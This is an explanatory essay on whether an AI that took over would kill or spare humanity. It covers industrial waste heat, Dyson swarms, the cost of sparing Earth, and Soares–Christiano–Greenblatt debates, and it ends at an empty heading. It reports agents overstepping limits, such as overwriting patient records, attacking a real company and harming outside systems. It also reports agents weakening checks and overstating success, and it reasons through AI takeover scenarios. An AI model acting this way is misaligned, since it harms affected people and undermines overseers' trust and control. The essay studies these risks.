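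Across 12 openly available models, the pressure raised violations of document rules from 32.2% to 43.6%, and violations of rules the user had stated from 4.7% to 8.5%. Ignorance was rarely the reason, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. In a sample of violations under pressure, agents cited the user's goal in 83% of cases, more often than any other justification.

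This supports Yudkowsky's claim that persistence causes damage, although the agents broke document rules in nearly a third of runs even without the extra pressure. The large gap between the two kinds of rule suggests that the agents' compliance depended heavily on where a rule came from. Results also varied widely between models. Under the added pressure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. The researchers added the persistence through prompts, so the experiment cannot show what happens when developers train persistence into a model.

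Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents a performance target that they could not reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible, because the other 25 had a laboratory value just above the limit. Minimax-M2.7 treated these values as probable typing errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25 records. Each of the 40 scenarios had one version that demanded the result and another that only made clear how desirable it was. Nine of the 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in at least a quarter of their runs, and the worst, xAI's Grok 4.20, did so in 62.8%.

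The patients' records resemble a textbook case of Russell's observation, except that the instructions included the constraint. The agent was supposed to recruit only people who met the medical criteria. It knew this but gave the target more weight.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of the same test, which is evidence that an AI can be good at hard tasks without damaging whatever is in the way. However, Anthropic reports in a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents that the same model attacked a real company during a test exercise. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the company shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. A perfect score on the test's 40 artificial scenarios is evidently weak evidence of how a model will behave in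 situations the test doesn't cover.

Agents also do damage on tasks they could finish properly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something nobody had authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The figure was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether the job was done would have missed these cases.

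Rates in ordinary use seem to be much lower, although the studies measure different things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% a severe case of an agent exaggerating its success. Both figures were close to zero in sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Tests may exaggerate the problem to some extent, since *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Still, even a 2% rate amounts to many sessions when agents write much of the world's software.

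Developers find similar behaviour in their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents.

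### Why this is not yet evidence of indifference

An agent that harms people while finishing a task has given their interests less weight than it should, but it may still give them some weight. In the worked example, a system that counted $a$ twice as heavily as $b$ would maximise $2\ln a + \ln b$ and choose about 67 units of $a$ and 33 of $b$. People would lose something compared with the even split, but far less than they would lose to a system that ignored $b$. Both systems lower $b$, so a fall in $b$ alone is not enough to tell them apart.

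Many of the violations also have more ordinary explanations. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents took unauthorised actions in 38.8% of tasks with ambiguous instructions and an average of 8.4% of other tasks, a difference that looks more like misunderstanding than disregard. Lee and colleagues' agents mostly justified their actions by what the user wanted, and a clerk who breaks a rule to please the boss is too obedient rather than indifferent to everyone. The September assessment found that Anthropic's models had acted recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had any goal beyond the task.

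Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violating runs, and each model that had any called between 61% and 96% of them unethical. The models could therefore recognise the wrong, at least afterwards. But their behaviour depended heavily on the setting. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when checking experimental data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. A fixed lack of concern for people would not by itself explain this gap, although an indifferent agent might behave better where it expected closer scrutiny.

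A better test of indifference would hold the task and the chance of getting caught constant and vary only how badly people would be hurt. An indifferent agent would break a rule to save a minute just as often when doing so would kill a patient as when it would delay a parcel. Anthropic ran a similar test on the most worrying of its security incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 harmed outside systems while repeatedly saying that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Strict indifference to people would not explain why it stopped, but stopping doesn't prove that it cared about them, since it may only have learned a rule against attacking real systems.

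## How industrial growth could kill people as a by-product, and what sparing them would cost

An indifferent AI that had taken over could cause people's deaths without ever attacking them. If it had a use for more machines and energy, it would probably begin an industrial expansion, in which AI-run factories, machines and energy use grow very fast, and this could make Earth unlivable. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would be much safer if the AI didn't want to grow quickly, because its other activities could also kill them.

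### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much hotter. At a steady temperature, the sunlight that Earth absorbs plus the waste heat must equal what it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If $F$ is the absorbed sunlight per square metre, $Q$ the waste heat per square metre and $T$ the temperature without waste heat, the warming is

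$$\Delta T = T\left[\left(1 + \frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right] \approx \frac{T}{4} \cdot \frac{Q}{F}$$

Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, and its surface averages 288 kelvin (15°C). Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would therefore warm the surface by about 0.7 K, or 0.6 K if the calculation instead uses 255 K, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space.

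People now release only about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases they have added trap about 2.7 watts. Waste heat is not a serious problem today, but it would become one if energy use kept doubling. Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research, and their formula gives the growth needed to reach each one.

| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
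|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | about 500 times | 9 |
| 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | about 1,000 times | 10 |
| 42 K | Earth starts to lose its liquid water | about 4,300 times | 12 |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, the nine doublings would take more than three centuries.

AI could make the economy grow much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast it could grow if AI and robots did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same. The paper calculates how quickly factories and machines could produce more of themselves, using official American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each needs. After allowing for the cost of robots and computers, harder mining and the time needed to build things,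 it estimates that the economy could double in about 1.2 years, or 2.2 years if a good part of the output went to consumption. Today's economy would first need several years to shift from services to heavy industry.

If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the 6 K level in nine years and the 12 K level a year later. After seven years, waste heat would account for only about 1.5 K of warming. These figures are for the warming Earth would eventually reach. The oceans would delay it by some years, but the machines would keep growing in the meantime. People can survive in cooled buildings as long as they have electricity and food, so failed harvests would probably kill many more of them than the heat itself.

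Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that such forecasts implicitly assume that AI will not automate everything. That assumption may hold for the next decade, but an AI that had taken over and no longer needed people would by definition have automated everything it depended on, so the forecasts are a weak objection here. The author also argues that competition makes slow growth hard to sustain, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast interview about the series.

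The harm from industrial growth depends partly on its energy source. Building enough factories and machines to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In an expansion powered by fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would therefore do great harm long before waste heat did. Nuclear power avoids the carbon dioxide but still produces waste heat. Solar panels on the ground heat the planet only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected, which in Balbi and Lingam's model is at most about 30% of the energy they collect. Even so, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K.

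The formula is crude and probably underestimates the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of future waste heat in the United States and western Europe, and it gave 0.36 K where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. It also leaves out any changes in the atmosphere. Because the growth is exponential, even a large error in the heat per machine changes the date very little. If machines gave off only a tenth as much heat, the planet would reach the same temperature after just three or four more doublings of the economy.

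### Land, water and living matter

Solar power gives off less heat but takes up more land. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a solar power system designed to copy itself as quickly as possible, with thin panels that need to last only a year. Such a system might need only days or weeks to produce the energy for a copy of itself. The whole economy might grow more slowly, since robots and computer chips are harder to make than panels. Panels on all the world's land would supply about 300 times as much energy as people use today, so the AI would run out of land after energy use had doubled just over eight times.

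An AI expanding its industry would probably take farmland early, because most of it is flat, sunny and close to roads. Factories and power stations also need fresh water for cooling, and many farms need it for irrigation. People would starve long before the AI had taken all the farmland or fresh water, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop when the famine began.

People's bodies are also a resource. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares extends the point to all living things, because plants and animals store energy, which is why other animals eat them. He says from memory that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunshine on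 the same area.

If that figure is right, burning every living thing on Earth would give the AI a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of sunshine. The atoms in people would be even less useful. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about a trillionth of the mass of Mercury. An AI that wanted raw materials would find nearly all of them elsewhere, so it would be much more likely to kill people by taking their farmland or heating the planet than by harvesting their atoms. The line is better read as a vivid way of saying that no resource is off limits to an indifferent AI.

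### Losing the sunlight

An AI that kept expanding would soon outgrow Earth. In space it could collect far more sunlight and give off heat without warming a planet. The largest project writers on the subject usually consider is a Dyson swarm, a set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that captures much of its light.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the sun. They were studying how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, not dangers to people. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space. After five years, that material has become new collectors, which beam power back so that the machines can dig faster. The model assumes that half the planet is suitable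 material and that a third of the sunlight falling on a collector becomes useful power. Under these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun completely at Mercury's distance, with about 4 kilograms of reflector per square metre. Earth would then be dark. It would still get some warmth from the collectors, which must give off waste heat as infrared radiation, but plants cannot grow in infrared light. People would notice little change for most of the project and then lose nearly all their sunlight within a few years.

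The estimate of "31 years and 85 days" is much too precise. Armstrong and Sandberg show that known physics allows such a project, but they assume that future machines can copy anything found in nature and automate any task. The five-year cycle is a guess, and a shorter one would make the project considerably faster. Armstrong and Sandberg are probably right that the details matter little once energy from existing collectors is used to build more. But an AI capable of this would very likely have expanded on Earth first, where its first factories would be. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and much more important way for people to die than the Dyson swarm. The dates above support his view, since an economy that doubled every year or two would make Earth dangerously hot within about twenty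 years.

A Dyson swarm outside Earth's orbit need not block Earth's sunlight, but it would send heat back inwards. A complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 K, according to *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), as reported in Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial swarm at just over twice Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 K. An AI could therefore have hundreds of billions of times the energy people use now and still leave Earth habitable. It would want more only if it had a use for more, as it would with most open-ended goals.

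### Why an indifferent AI would not leave Earth alone

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between Earth's resources and those in space. He is responding to the common objection that space is so large that an AI could mine the asteroids and would have no reason to bother with Earth. Earth holds only a tiny share of the Solar System's energy, but the AI could take it as well as the Sun's, and would have reason to if it got more out of Earth than it spent.

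This holds for a strictly indifferent AI, as long as it is not short of machines. A mining company with three crews sends them to the three richest deposits and may never mine a poor one. But the AI's machines can build more machines, so a shortage would not last long. A poor deposit might still be safe for a while if it was also remote, but the AI would start on Earth, which is not poor by the standards of the early expansion.

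Soares's argument does not require the gain to be large. The energy from burning forests, equal to ten days of sunshine, would be enough if burning them took less energy than it released. But such a small reason would be easy to outweigh, which limits the argument. How easy depends on what the AI would have to give up to spare people.

### What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

At Earth's distance $d$ from the Sun, sunlight has spread out over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. Earth, with radius $R$, catches only what falls on a disc of area $\pi R^2$. Its share of the Sun's light is therefore

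$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{R}{d}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.37 \times 10^6 \text{ m}}{1.50 \times 10^{11} \text{ m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or slightly less than half a billionth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion at the time, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he will not hand over the money just because he is rich. He would spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted the biscuit.

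Some people object that very rich people give away far more than $77. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault is only that wealth alone doesn't make anyone pay for something they don't want. Charitable giving is consistent with that, because people who give to charity want to. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to spare people only because the Solar System is so large, but it is no evidence about what an AI would want.

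The $77 is also too low for the simplest way of sparing Earth, which would be to leave a gap in the swarm. Yudkowsky does not calculate the size of the gap, but basic geometry gives it. The Sun is not a point. It is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and for people to see the whole of it, the gap has to let through light from every part of its face. With a solar radius of $6.96 \times 10^8$ metres and a swarm at Mercury's average distance of $r = 5.79 \times 10^{10}$ metres, the radius of the gap is

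$$\rho = 6.96 \times 10^8 \times \frac{d - r}{d} + R \times \frac{r}{d} \approx 4.3 \times 10^8 \text{ m}$$

and its share of the sphere is

$$\frac{\pi\rho^2}{4\pi r^2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

That is about 30,000 times Earth's share of the light, and it would cost Arnault roughly $2.3 million instead of $77. Nearly all the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and the AI could catch most of it with more collectors further out, which would bring the cost back down towards $77. The gap would have to follow Earth around the Sun, but each collector could turn edge-on for the short time it was in the way, and the average loss would be the same.

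The AI could instead close the gap and light Earth with lamps. If the collectors turned a third of the sunlight into power and the lamps turned half of that power into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about three billionths of the swarm's output. Arnault's bill would be about $460. So the half-billionth is roughly right if the AI makes some effort to limit the energy it gives up, but too small by a factor of 30,000 if it leaves the gap open.

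### What it would cost to wait

Even the larger figure would hardly matter to an AI that wanted to spread beyond the Solar System. The Sun is one of far more than a billion trillion stars in the galaxies that a spacecraft from Earth could in principle reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a finished Dyson swarm would need about six hours to power the launch of probes to every galaxy within the probes' range, if each probe carried a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. Being careful with Earth would mainly delay such an AI.

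Time matters because the universe's expansion is accelerating, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that something leaving Earth at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that about three of them slip out of reach each year. The volume of space within reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. Ord asks whether a future civilisation should hurry and answers "Not really." Waiting a million years would lose it about 0.02% of the galaxies, and the proportion would be about the same with slower spacecraft.

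Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. In his comment, Christiano estimates between a billionth and a trillionth, and thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

Ord's figure lets us check these guesses against each other. A one-month delay would mean a loss of about one part in 60 billion, which is well inside Christiano's range. A five-year delay would mean a loss of about one part in a billion. So even if Greenblatt's estimate of the delay were sixty times too low, his estimate of the loss would still be about right.

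Neither of them derives the delay from a model of how the AI would build things, and the month is the least well-supported number in the argument. A rough reconstruction is still possible. To keep Earth cool, the AI would have to move its growth into space before its industry had grown as large as it could. If it moved with half the factories it would otherwise have built, it would fall behind by about one doubling, which could take a year with present production methods or a few weeks with the fast-copying solar panels. A more powerful AI could double its industry faster, so keeping Earth cool would delay it less. This is presumably why Christiano thinks that people who expect extremely rapid growth should expect a delay of only hours or days.

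An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 1% less for each year of delay, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of what it wanted, which is tens of millions of times more than the loss of galaxies. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also gain less from taking over and would have more reason to make a deal with people. An AI in a race with other AIs could also lose a lot from a month's delay, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing.

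### Keeping Earth, keeping people or keeping scanned minds

An AI could spare people in several ways, and the cheaper ones would preserve much less of what people value.

Of the ways to spare people, keeping Earth intact would take the most resources. The AI would have to leave the sunlight, the climate, the oceans and most of the land alone, but Greenblatt thinks this would still take less than a billionth of its resources. People could go on living roughly as they do now, although they would be disempowered.

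Keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than keeping Earth cool. The AI could let the oceans boil outside, as long as the shelters stayed cool and had air, water and food. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food would take much more, because crops store only about 1% of the light they receive. Growing it all under lamps would take about 80 trillion watts of light, which is four times the world's present energy use but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. The shelters would have to be ready before the harvests failed, and building enough for everyone might take longer than keeping Earth cool for an extra month.

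Sparing people would take the fewest resources if the AI scanned their brains and ran the scans as computer programs, which is called uploading. Greenblatt estimates that this would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, perhaps less. Storing the scans without running them would take almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 100 terabytes per brain and calculate that a gram of diamond, with its atoms arranged to record data, could hold scans of everyone in Britain. At that density, scans of everyone alive would fit into about 130 grams. Nobody knows how to make such a scan, or whether the running scan would be the same person. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival only if the person agrees to it, or would accept it after thinking it over.

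These differences matter because an AI that cared only slightly about people would have some reason to choose whichever option satisfied that care with the fewest resources. If it cared whether people survived but not how they lived, it might leave them in a shelter on a dead planet, or as scans in storage. An AI that cared slightly about people getting what they want would have a reason to use the extra fraction of a billionth of available resources to spare Earth itself.

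### When the price is low enough

Let $c$ be the share of everything the AI wants that it would lose by sparing people, and let $w$ be the value it places on their survival as a share of the same total. With nothing else at stake, it will spare them if

$$w > c$$

A strictly indifferent AI has $w = 0$, so any cost above zero is too high. It would not wait even a second to spare people. This would still be true if the Solar System were a thousand times larger, because $c$ would be smaller but not zero. Soares and Yudkowsky are right about this AI, because sparing people is very likely to cost it something on a planet that is full of energy, metal and farmland and already has its factories on it.

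Slight concern for people reverses this result. Suppose an AI valued people's survival at one millionth of everything else it wanted, far less than most people would give up to save a stranger. If it wanted only the Sun's energy, it would refuse to leave a simple gap in the swarm, which would mean giving up 14 millionths of that energy, but it would be willing to run the lamps. If it wanted the galaxies and was patient, its loss from a month's delay would be about 60,000 times smaller than the value it placed on people's survival.

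## Whether an AI might care about people slightly, and whether that would be enough

To spare people, a patient AI would have to give up only about a billionth of what it could eventually have. The ant argument therefore applies to such an AI only if it cares too little about people to give up even that much. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident it would care so little. Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI that had taken over would very probably not care enough, or would care about the wrong thing.

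### Why an AI might care a little

A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

He thinks people have these small concerns because their preferences formed in a messy way, and he expects AI training to be messy too. Some of the small preferences that training produces could easily be about people, since people built the AI and have dealt with it from the start. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people, and reward the systems for at least appearing kind.

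Yudkowsky's arithmetic about open-ended desires works for small preferences too. If an AI ended up with 100 small preferences, and each had an independent 2% chance of favouring the survival of existing people, at least one probably would. The idea that an AI would have many varied desires therefore supports both Yudkowsky's argument and the argument that it would care about people slightly. But if the chance for each preference is only one in a million, the chance that any of them favours people's survival falls to about one in 10,000. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance for each preference. Christiano acknowledges that a few of the preferences might be for people to suffer or die.

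Christiano's main evidence is humanity. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to study, and he estimates that they collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the interests of weaker creatures. One example is limited evidence, but it isn't cherry-picked, because even an unkind species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%.

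### Why Soares and Yudkowsky expect too little

Soares writes in the same essay that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that would last even after the AI became far more capable and thought through its values, so a new chatbot's politeness would not count.

Yudkowsky's reason is that human kindness has a peculiar history. People evolved in small groups that depended on exchanging favours. They could not calculate exactly who was related to whom, so they were kind to neighbours in general, and they understood other people partly by feeling what those people felt. An AI has none of this history. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less peculiar, because other minds would have their own long lists, and some of those causes would presumably also favour kindness.

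Which of them is right depends on how many of the causes kindness requires. Suppose there are ten, and a new kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of having each. If any one is enough to produce a trace of kindness, the mind will almost certainly have some. If all ten are necessary, the chance is about one in a thousand. Very weak care seems more likely to need only one or two causes than all ten, which favours Christiano. Care that stays directed at the right beings may need more.

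Christiano does find one difference between people and AI compelling. Evolution mostly shaped people before they were clever enough to notice when kindness did not benefit them. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer, so if kindness kept lowering its reward, training would eventually remove that kindness. He thinks this matters only if kindness is a real handicap in training. It probably isn't for a chatbot, but it might be for an agent that developers reward for hitting targets, like the one that altered patients' records to fill a clinical trial.

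A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes, published by Redwood Research, gives only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with enough care for people. The reader reasons that developers who managed to give an AI lasting concern for people would probably also have managed to prevent a takeover, so a takeover would be evidence that the concern was missing. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but 1% seems too low. An AI that cared slightly about people might still take over because it wanted something else much more, just as someone might cheat a friend out of a fortune and still prefer the friend to stay alive.

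### An AI that likes people might prefer altered ones

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to people, but he doubts that it would care about the people who actually exist. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore narrower than it first appears.

He compares this with the way people might preserve nature. Someone who loved wild places and had unlimited power might stop the animals in them from suffering, or rearrange the landscape to suit human taste. The result might be beautiful, but it would no longer be the original nature. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might end up with only an imitation of it.

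This changes the rule for when an AI would spare people. Let $v_p$ be the value it places on existing people and $v_s$ the value it places on the best substitute it could make with the same resources. It will keep the existing people only if

$$v_p - v_s > c$$

where $c$ is the extra cost of keeping them. An AI could be fond of people, so that $v_p$ was large, and still replace them if it liked the substitute slightly more. Slight care in the strict sense avoids the problem, because only the survival of existing people can satisfy a wish for existing people to survive. The danger is that training produces a looser liking for something that people happen to provide. Greenblatt's reader imagines an AI that learned to value approval and ran crude simulations of people who praised its work all day.

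An AI that wanted to give existing people what they want would still have to decide what that meant. Soares asks whether it would let a baby grow up. If it granted everyone's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would avoid harm. Christiano answers that someone who is trying to help will normally try something else if those being helped hate it. That seems right for the worst mistakes, since hardly anyone wants to be killed and people can say so. His answer is less reassuring about slow changes that people agree to one at a time. Soares accepted during the argument that an AI might keep people alive and reshape them to its liking.

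Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the debate, thinks a mind that reflected carefully on kindness might stop favoring existing people and conclude that they deserve no more than all the people who could exist in their place. Christiano doubts that most humans would conclude this, however long they thought about it. He may well be right, but what humans would conclude is only weak evidence of what an AI would.

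### What ants might get from people who served them

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests. He tells the story through a series of invented human memoirs. The humans' devotion to ants goes far beyond slight care, but the results are still strange.

In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the system maximizes their satisfaction. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. This is the substitution problem again, because the humans value the act of rescuing ants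 more than the ants' safety.

Another memoir is set much later, when human scientists fill laboratories on Mars and are spreading through the galaxy, all to protect ants from disease, meteorites and the ageing of the Sun. The humans treat the anthill as sacred and may not change it. The ants live safely, unaware that other planets exist. Conitzer worries that this devotes the whole universe to one species, and that the ants might have liked to live on other planets even if it meant slightly different anthills. But it would be a wonderful outcome for an ant in the path of Hawking's reservoir, because the ants, though disempowered, are alive and their homes are intact.

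The last memoir is by an engineer at the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. The council has decided, after some controversy, that they would want to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop rapidly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature. The council might fall back on its own idea of what is good for ants.

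This is a stronger warning about how people might live under a well-meaning superintelligence than about whether they would survive. Ants can't tell us whether they want to board a spaceship, but people can say they would rather stay home, and an AI that had learned from human writing would understand them. It could respect that answer without solving any deep puzzle about human wishes. Beyond survival, Conitzer wants an AI that uses its abilities fully for people's benefit while they keep some control, and he finds no version of the story in which the ants get both that benefit and that control.

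### When slight care would not be enough

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because someone else would compensate them for it. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough.

An AI's care for people might be too slight to protect them. Greenblatt's sceptical reader describes an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and values the use of a star at 1,000 units. It would give up eight million stars rather than kill everyone, so the reader assumes it would slow its expansion to spare people. But by Ord's figures, three galaxies slip out of reach each year. If each has at least 50 billion stars, the AI would be willing to wait for less than half an hour. It might do no more than store scans of everyone's brains. An AI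 that cared about people by a fixed amount could therefore seem kind while its ambitions were small, then become ruthless once it could reach other galaxies.

Impatience could have the same effect. Suppose an AI values everything a fraction $r$ less for each year of delay, values people's survival at a millionth of everything else, and would have to wait a month. It will spare them only if

$$r < \frac{10^{-6}}{1/12} \approx 0.0012\% \text{ per year}$$

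Ordinary interest rates are more than a thousand times higher. Greenblatt's case for survival therefore depends on an AI being far more patient than people are with their money. This is quite possible, since an AI need not grow old, but nobody has shown that training would produce such patience.

An AI might have to give up even more to protect people if it were racing another AI. Suppose two equal AIs are dividing up the Solar System, and one of them moves its industry into space early to keep Earth cool. If it falls one doubling behind, its rival will be twice its size, and it might end up with a third of the total instead of half. Caring slightly about people could not justify losing a third of what it would otherwise have had. If both accepted this delay, neither would lose anything to the other, so they would have good reason to agree to it. Greenblatt is concerned about AIs that cannot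 make such an agreement or cannot check that the other is keeping it.

An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely act on tiny priorities unrelated to what they are already doing, because organising the work takes more effort than they think the result justifies. For example, someone who would pay a penny to save a beetle doesn't go looking for beetles to save. This weakens Christiano's argument from the $100 a little, because people give nothing to many causes they would gladly support for that amount. But Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to neglect people for this reason, and he is probably right. An AI that was rebuilding the planet would have to plan for every part of it, so it would find eight billion people hard to overlook.

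### How today's models value human lives

Current AI systems offer some evidence about which preferences training leaves behind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which outcome number $i$ has an average utility $m_i$ and a spread $s_i$, so that the chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

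$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers varied the number of people saved, $N$, and fitted a utility curve $U = a \ln N + b$ for each country. They used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

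Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended these rates, so they support Christiano's view that training leaves many stray preferences behind. The rates are ugly, but they are far from indifference. An AI that gave an American life a tenth of the weight of a Japanese one would still give it a hundred million times more weight than an AI that gave it a billionth.

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and more money later. The value GPT-4o placed on later money fell steeply at first as the delay grew, then more slowly, as it often does for people. An AI this impatient about its own projects would mind the first month of delay more than any later month, and Greenblatt thinks sparing people would delay it by about a month.

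Other researchers dispute that these numbers measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o, using a scale that included "No preference". The model chose that answer for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. This suggests that the ranking comes partly from forcing the model to choose. It does not prove that the model values everyone equally, because the model may have learned to give neutral answers to awkward questions.

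How strongly a model prefers one outcome to another also depends on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, and saving lives stayed above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essays, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, compared with two in the video scripts and none in the other settings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models contradict themselves in patterned ways even when the wording and order stay the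 same, so the contradictions are more than random noise around a single ranking.

The more serious question is whether a model's stated preferences affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models consistently ranked outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. If the rankings motivated the models, they should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to do well had a much larger effect, with judges preferring that work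 76.8% of the time.

The models did respond when winning would fund something harmful. Judges then preferred their work only 40.5% of the time over work for a competition with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. So deliberate training against harm seems to have affected what the models did, while the stray rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found did not. This weakens the case for relying on accidental kindness, although the models may not have believed in the sponsor.

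### How today's models treat less capable beings

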